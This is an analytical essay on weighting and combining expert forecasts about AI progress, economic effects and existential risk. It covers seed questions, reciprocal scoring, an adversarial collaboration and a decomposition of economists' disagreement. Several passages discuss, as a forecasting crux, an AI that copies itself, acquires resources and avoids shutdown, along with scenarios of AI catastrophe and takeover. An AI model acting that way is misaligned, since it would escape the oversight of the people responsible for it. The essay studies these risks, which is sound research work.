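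The panellists' written reasons show that some had relevant evidence. Many who gave high probabilities cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, which later turned out to be Navier–Stokes. One expert with a low forecast cited the president of the Clay Institute, which awards the prizes, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing to any of the problems. Others gave low forecasts because the prize itself takes years to be awarded, so the outcome doesn't show that they misjudged AI.

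All the expert groups gave similar forecasts on the Millennium question, so no profession did clearly better than the others. Across LEAP's first three surveys, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers differed significantly in only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%), when chance alone would produce about 5%. A weighting scheme for this panel would therefore have to distinguish between individuals rather than professions.

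### Where slower forecasts were right

Most forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and as of October 2026 it had not. This counts in favor of slower forecasts, but it makes a poor seed question because most forecasters gave the same answer. The predictions on which they differ can't be scored yet. In May 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, whereas LEAP's median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030. Company leaders were the most accurate group on AI's capabilities in Todd's comparison, but they could still prove the least accurate on jobs.

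Forecasts of very fast progress have also missed. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI develops into superintelligence by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, two of the scenario's writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Averaging over individual predictions instead gives 75%. In July 2026 they raised their estimate to about 75%. Most of the scenario's non-numerical predictions were on schedule. The scenario underestimated revenue, projecting $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

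Earlier records were also mixed. A 2023 analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that forecasters answering AI questions in a tournament with cash prizes had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, also from 2023, checked 32 milestones that 352 AI researchers had dated in 2016, and judged their timing about right overall. Weighting a panel by that record in 2023 would have given it little reason to expect AI's mathematical results in 2026.

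### Should people who expected fast progress count for more?

The best reason to weight experts by their track record is that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt in which both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated benchmark progress between 2021 and 2023. Forecasters made the same error in the 2022 tournament and in LEAP's 2025 forecasts, after they had had time to learn from it. If someone's forecasting method has predicted too little progress three times, we can reasonably expect it to do so again. Revenue strengthens the case because, unlike benchmarks, it measures what customers will pay for.

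But most of these results have the same cause. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would last, and that forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one turned out too low. Someone who assumed the new trend would continue would have forecast progress on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's tasks well, but the same assumption will make them wrong on several questions at once if progress slows in 2027. Todd also says that the forecasts improved after the end of 2025, once these errors had become clear. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the most common view among superforecasters used to be that AI would matter about as much as a "technology of the decade" by 2040, but by spring 2026 the most common view had shifted to a "technology of the century". Weights based on their forecasts from 2022 or 2025 would penalise them for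 views that many no longer hold.

Questions that ask when something will happen bias early track records toward experts who expect fast progress. Suppose two experts forecast when AI will reach each of ten milestones, and one expects them all around 2028 while the other expects them around 2045. By 2030, only the milestones AI has already reached can be scored, and the first expert will be closer on almost all of them. For example, the Millennium Prize survey's forecast of 2054 could be shown in 2026 to be too late, but could not be shown to be too early until after 2054. Questions about a fixed date, such as the best FrontierMath score on 31 December 2027, avoid this bias because they can be scored on that date however fast or slow progress is.

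The record justifies giving these people some extra weight on near-term capabilities, where the worst forecasters consistently guessed too low. It is much weaker evidence about growth or jobs. To forecast growth in the 2040s, experts need to judge how fast firms will reorganise, which tasks people will still do and how governments will respond, and no resolved AI question has tested those judgments well. In the 421-person survey, forecasters who as a group forecast benchmarks well were wrong in one direction about revenue and in the other about public concern.

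### Measures of skill that need no outcomes

Organisers can score experts before outcomes are known by how close their forecasts are to the panel's median. A group's median is usually more accurate than its members, as it was in the 2022 tournament, so people who are often near it are probably accurate too. The psychologists Pavel Atanasov and Mark Himmelstein compared many ways of identifying good forecasters without accuracy data, and found that measures based on peers' forecasts and on how people update their own were among the best. The typical measure had a correlation of only about 0.2 with accuracy, so it explained about 4% of the differences in accuracy between people.

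Scoring experts by how close their forecasts are to their peers' fails when the whole panel is wrong in the same direction. In July 2025 Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few people to predict the progress that AI made in mathematics the following year, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Such a score would have ranked Schmidt near the bottom. This is a serious objection because panels about AI have often been wrong in the same direction.

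Reciprocal scoring gives forecasters a reason to think carefully about questions that may never resolve. Organisers divide forecasters into two groups that can't communicate, and reward each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. Since the groups can't coordinate on a number, a forecaster's best strategy is usually to work out what careful people would conclude from the evidence. In a 2021 experiment by Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, people rewarded this way were about as accurate, on questions whose answers could be checked, as people rewarded directly for accuracy.

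The method rewards forecasters for knowing their peers' shared mistakes as well as the truth. If most participants in 2022 thought that recent AI progress was hype, a forecaster who knew better would have scored highest by predicting that they would forecast accordingly. In the tournament, participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts reportedly gave lower estimates of existential risk. Short-run accuracy had no such relationship with those estimates. Organisers who weighted people by their skill at predicting others' forecasts would therefore have reported a lower risk, with no evidence from outcomes that the lower figure was more accurate.

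Reasoning tests measure general abilities such as numeracy and logical thinking. In Recchia and colleagues' COVID-19 study, the most numerate members of the public forecast better than the rest. The Forecasting Research Institute is developing a short test to identify promising forecasters. Such tests could help organisers recruit a panel or leave out people who don't understand probabilities. The tests are less useful for ranking AI specialists, because superforecasters are strong at this kind of reasoning but gave the lowest probabilities to the AI results in the 2022 tournament.

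### A workable seed set

To try performance weighting on AI, a panel could start by asking questions in several areas in the same week of January 2027 and resolving them at the end of that year.

| Area | Example of a seed question |
|---|---|
| Capability | Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, as measured by METR |
| Business | Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in December |
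| Use at work | Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI (about 4% in late 2024) |
| Physical work | Share of US rideshare trips in driverless cars (0.27% in late 2024) |
| Jobs | Change in US white-collar employment over the year |
| Public opinion | Share of Americans who name technology as the country's top problem |

Experts would give their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for each question, as in the classical model. They would all answer in the same week, so that a new AI release doesn't help only those who answer late.

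The areas matter more than the number of questions. Survey statisticians estimate how many independent observations a set of *n* related ones is worth with the formula

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

where *m* is the number of questions in each area and *r* is the correlation between scores on questions in the same area. With 24 questions in six areas and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 24 / 2.5, or about 10, which is the minimum that Cooke considers workable. If all 24 questions were about benchmarks, it would be about 2. Adding more questions to the same six areas could never raise it above 12. Even this is optimistic, because a year of fast progress could affect several areas at once.

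The 2025 survey showed how easily small flaws can spoil a question. Its starting figure for AI revenue was $4.7 billion, which relied on an OpenAI number from August 2024, but the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Cotra also misread the question as asking for the year's total revenue, and the makers of OSWorld changed most of its tasks halfway through the year. Organisers should state the latest figure, define each measure and fix the version of every benchmark. They should also drop benchmarks that AI has nearly mastered, such as the original FrontierMath problems, because experts will now all give about the same answer.

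The panel should include a simple trend extrapolation, scored like the experts. If the extrapolation beats most of the experts, as it did in the 2022 tournament, their scores provide little evidence about who has insight beyond the trend.

Organisers could then test whether skill carries over between areas. They would set the weights using only the capability and business questions, then compare the weighted panel with an equally weighted one on the questions about work, jobs and public opinion. Repeating this with the 2028 questions would show whether the same people stayed ahead. If the weighted panel did no better than the equally weighted one at forecasting employment one year ahead, there would be little reason to use the weights for forecasts of employment in 2050.

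## What should be done when experts keep disagreeing?

We cannot yet judge from track records which AI experts to trust about the long run, so it matters whether debate can lead them to agree. The organisers of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave participants time and incentives to debate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion over four months. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

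The groups stayed far apart. The median AI expert finally put the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and the chance that it would cause human extinction at 3%. The median superforecaster put them at 2.13% and 0.38%. The two groups have since proved about equally accurate on short-run questions, so neither has had much reason to defer to the other.

Some readers thought the debate had been too shallow. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about human extinction from AI before, and that a couple of months was not enough time to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions.

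### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute tested that objection in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of AI-caused extinction below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited 11 people concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers and generalists whom staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, had recommended.

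Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarise the other's view and look for evidence that would settle the disagreement. They also argued on an online forum. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

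| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

After eight weeks, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower estimate than the least worried member of the concerned group. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the growing response to AI from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4, rather than to the sceptics' arguments.

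Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result. In a final survey, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched the other side's own. But a reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* pointed out that the sceptics' version left out the first item on the concerned group's own list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics' own leading argument was that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out. Each side was multiplying probabilities, the concerned group for survival and the sceptics for extinction. With five steps that each have an even chance, the probability of extinction is 3% if extinction requires all five and 97% if survival does.

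Adversarial collaborations in other subjects also seldom end in agreement. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in one. About 34% said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated.

### How much did the cruxes explain?

A crux is a point that would change two people's main conclusions if they changed their minds about it. The participants and organisers proposed about 250 candidate cruxes and collected forecasts on 37 of them, all but one due to resolve by 2030. For each, participants estimated the probability of the event and the risk of catastrophe if it happened.

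A good crux has to be both uncertain and important. Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and the chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030 at 35%. They would raise their estimate of catastrophe to 28% if that happened and lower it to 15.7% if it did not. That is a strong crux by the standards of this project, but learning the answer would be only about 2% as informative as learning whether the catastrophe will happen.

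One of the best cruxes for bringing the two sides together was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The table gives each group's median chance that an event would happen by 2030, then its median risk of catastrophe if the event happened and if it did not.

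| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Risk if yes | Risk if no | Sceptics: chance | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find an AI that can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their views | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their views | 30% | 28% | 16.7% | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
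| War between major powers | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.12% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% | 0.1% |

If evaluators found such an AI, the sceptics would raise their estimate tenfold, but only to 1%. Each group would also change its estimate considerably if its own peers did, which suggests that people rely on those they trust to tell them when the evidence has changed. The mathematics question is now the most instructive. AI has since solved famous open problems, earlier than most forecasters expected, and neither group had thought that such an event would be much evidence about the risk.

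Arithmetic partly limits how much a single question can be expected to narrow the gap. A forecaster's present probability has to equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. Someone who says 0.1% today therefore cannot think there is more than a 10% chance that they will one day say 1%, because a 10% chance of 1% already contributes 0.1% to the average. If a single question could be expected to close most of the gap, the two sides would already be closer. Several surprises together might do more, but the organisers did not ask about combinations.

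Differences over timing explain more of the disagreement than differences over any near-term event. Both groups put the chance of AI exceeding people in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 at about 90%. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make life very bad, and the sceptics gave 30%. Several sceptics also thought their own low figures were alarming, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

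The two groups still differed in their starting points. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began from the fact that more intelligent species, especially humans, have often driven less intelligent ones extinct. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises the mathematician Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people with the same prior beliefs cannot go on disagreeing once they all know one another's probabilities. These participants knew one another's probabilities but did not share prior beliefs, so the theorem gives no reason to expect them to converge.

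### Is the disagreement about AI's progress or its effects?

Conditional forecasts can also show where experts disagree about the economy. Karger and colleagues collected such forecasts between October 2025 and February 2026. After they removed experts who did not meet their criteria, the sample consisted of 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

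Each participant read slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030, much like the ones LEAP used. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost any freelance software job that takes an experienced person five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid scenario, AI can also compress years of research into months or days. Participants gave each scenario a probability, then forecast growth and other outcomes overall and within each scenario. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14%. Their median forecasts for annual growth in 2025–2029 were 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one, 3.3% in the rapid one and 2.5% overall.

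The researchers then split the total variance of the forecasts into four parts. Let *Y* be growth, *I* an economist picked at random, *R* whether progress is rapid, and *m* the panel's average growth forecast given *R*. Then

Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *R*, *I*)] + E[Var(E[*Y* | *R*, *I*] | *R*)] + E[Var(*m* | *I*)] + Var(E[*m* | *I*])

The table lists the four terms in the same order, with their shares for the economists.

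| What varies | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome in a given scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about the outcome in a given scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

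Most of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty. The rest comes from disagreement, nearly all of it about what would happen in a given scenario rather than how likely rapid progress is.

The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the reverse in 2025: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, economists who expect little from AI and those who expect explosive growth largely accept the same economic theory but make different assumptions about what AI will be able to do.

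A small example shows how both could be right. Suppose two economists expect 2% growth unless AI progress is rapid. Economist A gives rapid progress a 10% chance and expects 3.5% growth if it happens. Economist B gives it 30% and expects 10% growth. Their overall forecasts are

A: 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 3.5% = 2.15%

B: 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% = 4.4%

The gap is 2.25 points. If A adopted B's probability but kept the 3.5% growth figure, A's forecast would rise to 2.45%, closing 0.30 points of the gap. If A adopted B's growth figure but kept the 10% probability, the forecast would rise to 2.8%, closing 0.65 points. The other 1.30 points close only if A changes both, because a higher probability of rapid progress raises the forecast more when the growth expected from it is also higher.

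If B instead adopts A's probability, B's estimate falls to 2.8%, which closes 1.60 points of the 2.25-point gap. Disagreement about the pace of AI therefore accounts for 13% of the gap when A adopts B's probability and 71% when B adopts A's. The arrival date matters much more to someone who thinks advanced AI would transform the economy than to someone who expects it to add a point or so to growth.

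The economists in the survey mostly resemble A. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a probability of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. Raising the probability from 6.7% to 20% changes a typical growth forecast for 2030 by less than 0.2 percentage points, because the slow and rapid scenarios differ by only 1.3 points. So disagreement about pace could hardly explain much of the variance in this group's forecasts.

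### How far can the decomposition be trusted?

The largest problem is labelling, because disagreement about the outcome in a given scenario includes everything economists dispute about growth, such as ageing populations, trade wars and falling immigration. About two-thirds of the 16.1% for 2030 comes from forecasts that assume slow or moderate progress, where much of the dispute may be unrelated to AI.

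The calculation also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, because participants gave full ranges only for the rapid scenario and for their overall forecast. As a result, it counts disagreement about whether AI progress will be slow or moderate as disagreement about AI's effects. Economists differed most on this point, and the middle half of them gave the slow scenario probabilities from 16.8% to 60%. But shifting that much probability from moderate to slow lowers a typical growth forecast by only about a quarter of a percentage point, which is too little to overturn the result.

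Some answers were inconsistent. If B's two scenarios are 2% and 10% growth, with a 30% chance of the second, that difference alone gives B's overall forecast a standard deviation of at least 3.7 points, so B's 80% range for growth should be more than nine points wide. An economist who held B's views but gave an overall range of 2% to 7% would have contradicted themselves. The researchers dropped such cases, which made up 11% to 21% of the economists' answers, depending on the question. The people most likely to fail this check are those who think rapid progress is probable and expect it to have large effects, and their forecasts also depend most on the pace of progress.

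Participants may also have read the scenarios differently. One economist might imagine rapid progress as barely crossing the threshold, and another as going far past it. Participants' written reasons suggest that those who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics. The problem is more serious for 2050 because the scenarios stop in 2030. Two people who assume the same AI in 2030 can still expect very different AI in 2040, and the method counts the resulting difference in their forecasts as disagreement about economics.

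Few of the people invited took part, and Karger and colleagues accept that they may have missed those with the most extreme beliefs about AI. They also wonder whether showing historical data in the survey drew forecasts closer to past values.

Two simpler comparisons support the finding without relying on fitted curves. Economists who gave rapid progress an above-average probability forecast only slightly higher growth than the others. And when LEAP's panellists answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, they gave rapid progress a higher probability than before, but their economic forecasts were much the same. So there is fairly good evidence that economists like these would still disagree in their economic forecasts if they agreed on the pace of AI. The evidence is much weaker for the dispute between economists and the leaders of AI companies, and Cunningham may well be right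 about that one.

Organisers also need to know the reasons behind forecasts that agree. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, experts expected the world's largest data centres to have 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030 and superforecasters expected 86, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But some panellists thought the building boom and the high valuations of AI companies were a bubble, while others thought AI agents would let companies earn far more without hiring. The median forecast does not show this disagreement, which would matter to a pension fund.

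### Should organisers combine forecasts that conflict?

One argument for always combining forecasts is that averages are usually more accurate than the typical individual, as they were in the 2022 tournament. Another is that if no average is published, a minister who receives 20 conflicting forecasts will still combine them informally, probably by trusting whoever is most familiar or most convenient, whereas readers can at least inspect a published rule.

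David Keith argued in 1996, and Granger Morgan in 2014, that analysts should not average experts who hold different models of how the world works. The share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is right, and it depends on who was invited. The adversarial collaboration is an extreme case. The mean of all 22 final forecasts is about 12%, and the median is 2.2%, halfway between the most worried sceptic and the least worried concerned participant. If the organisers had recruited three sceptics for every concerned participant, with the same spread of views within each group, the mean would have been about 6% and the median no higher than 2%, even though nobody's evidence about AI would have changed.

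Keith and Morgan's objection applies most strongly to a single figure. A pooled distribution that keeps both peaks shows that the experts disagree, though producing it still requires a weight for each view. Averaging cancels individual errors, but it cannot settle whether the world changes slowly or whether smarter species displace others. On that question, 22 forecasts may contain only two independent opinions.

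Some researchers would replace the single probability with a range. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* gives the example of a die on which one side certainly has a star and three others might. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1 in 6, which the paper calls belief, and at most 4 in 6, which it calls plausibility. Reporting both figures separates chance from ignorance, and ignorance is the larger problem with AI risk. However, a range from 0.1% to 20% doesn't help the decision-maker choose how cautious to be within it, though the decision-maker may be the right person to make that choice.

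A middle course is to report a separate forecast for each cluster of experts who reason in similar ways. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) do something similar in the *International AI Safety Report*, which sets out three plausible paths to 2030: progress slows or stalls, continues at its present rate, or speeds up dramatically. Decision-makers can then test a policy against each.

Clusters of experts should be based on their reasoning rather than their job titles, since experts disagree more within professions than between them. Growth forecasters, for example, might be divided by whether they expect rapid AI progress to speed up research, or expect slow adoption and shortages of energy and chips to hold growth back. Organisers still have to decide where one cluster ends and the next begins, and politicians can quote whichever cluster suits them. Publishing the number of experts in each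 cluster, along with every individual forecast, makes selective quoting easier to spot.

### Which decisions need one number?

Experts often do not have to agree, because the same choice is best under every view. Suppose a safety measure would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by a quarter, and a government puts a monetary value on the loss. The measure is worth 0.03% of that loss at the sceptics' risk estimate of 0.12%, and 5% at the concerned group's estimate of 20%. Both groups should support the measure if it costs 0.01% of the loss and reject it if it costs 10%. Their disagreement matters only if the cost is between 0.03% and 5%. In that range, a government that relies on the panel's mean may reach the opposite decision from one that relies on its median.

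One of the sceptics made the same point about larger risks, arguing that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying calls for the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both are far too high.

One policy in the economic survey comes close to passing this test. In every group, between 69% and 79% of respondents supported retraining for workers in industries at high risk of automation, whatever they expected from AI. But several economists warned that retraining might not keep pace with automation if progress were rapid, so it is a safe choice in the slow and moderate scenarios but a doubtful one in the rapid scenario. A government could adopt it now and prepare a stronger policy in case it fails.

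The dispute over a federal job guarantee is of a different kind. Only 13.7% of economists supported one, compared with 57.1% of the public, although the two groups' overall forecasts for growth and employment were not far apart. Better forecasting or averaging would do little to settle this disagreement.

When experts disagree about what will happen, a government can sometimes make its plans depend on events. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench measures that don't work and waiting can leave society exposed. Cruxes are natural triggers for such plans. For example, a government could agree today on stricter rules that take effect if evaluators find an AI that can copy itself and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would multiply the sceptics' estimate by ten. This approach works only if the warning comes before the harm, which the concerned group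 doubts. Their estimate barely depends on whether evaluators find such an AI by 2030.

Some decisions need a single number. An insurer has to set one premium, a regulator that bans systems above a 1% risk needs one risk estimate, and a finance ministry needs one growth path for its budget. For these decisions, officials should choose the rule for combining forecasts before they see the forecasts, so that nobody can pick a rule to get the answer they prefer. An equally weighted linear pool is a reasonable default when experts disagree about which model is right, because it keeps each expert's view in the result.

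Even then, the average may be the wrong number to take from the pool. Economists A and B forecast growth of 2.15% and 4.4%, which average about 3.3%. But A thinks there is a 90% chance of 2% growth and B thinks there is a 70% chance, so the pooled chance is 80%. A ministry that borrowed on the assumption of 3.3% growth would probably fall short, and both economists would agree. It would do better to budget for 2% and decide separately what to do with the extra money if rapid growth arrives.
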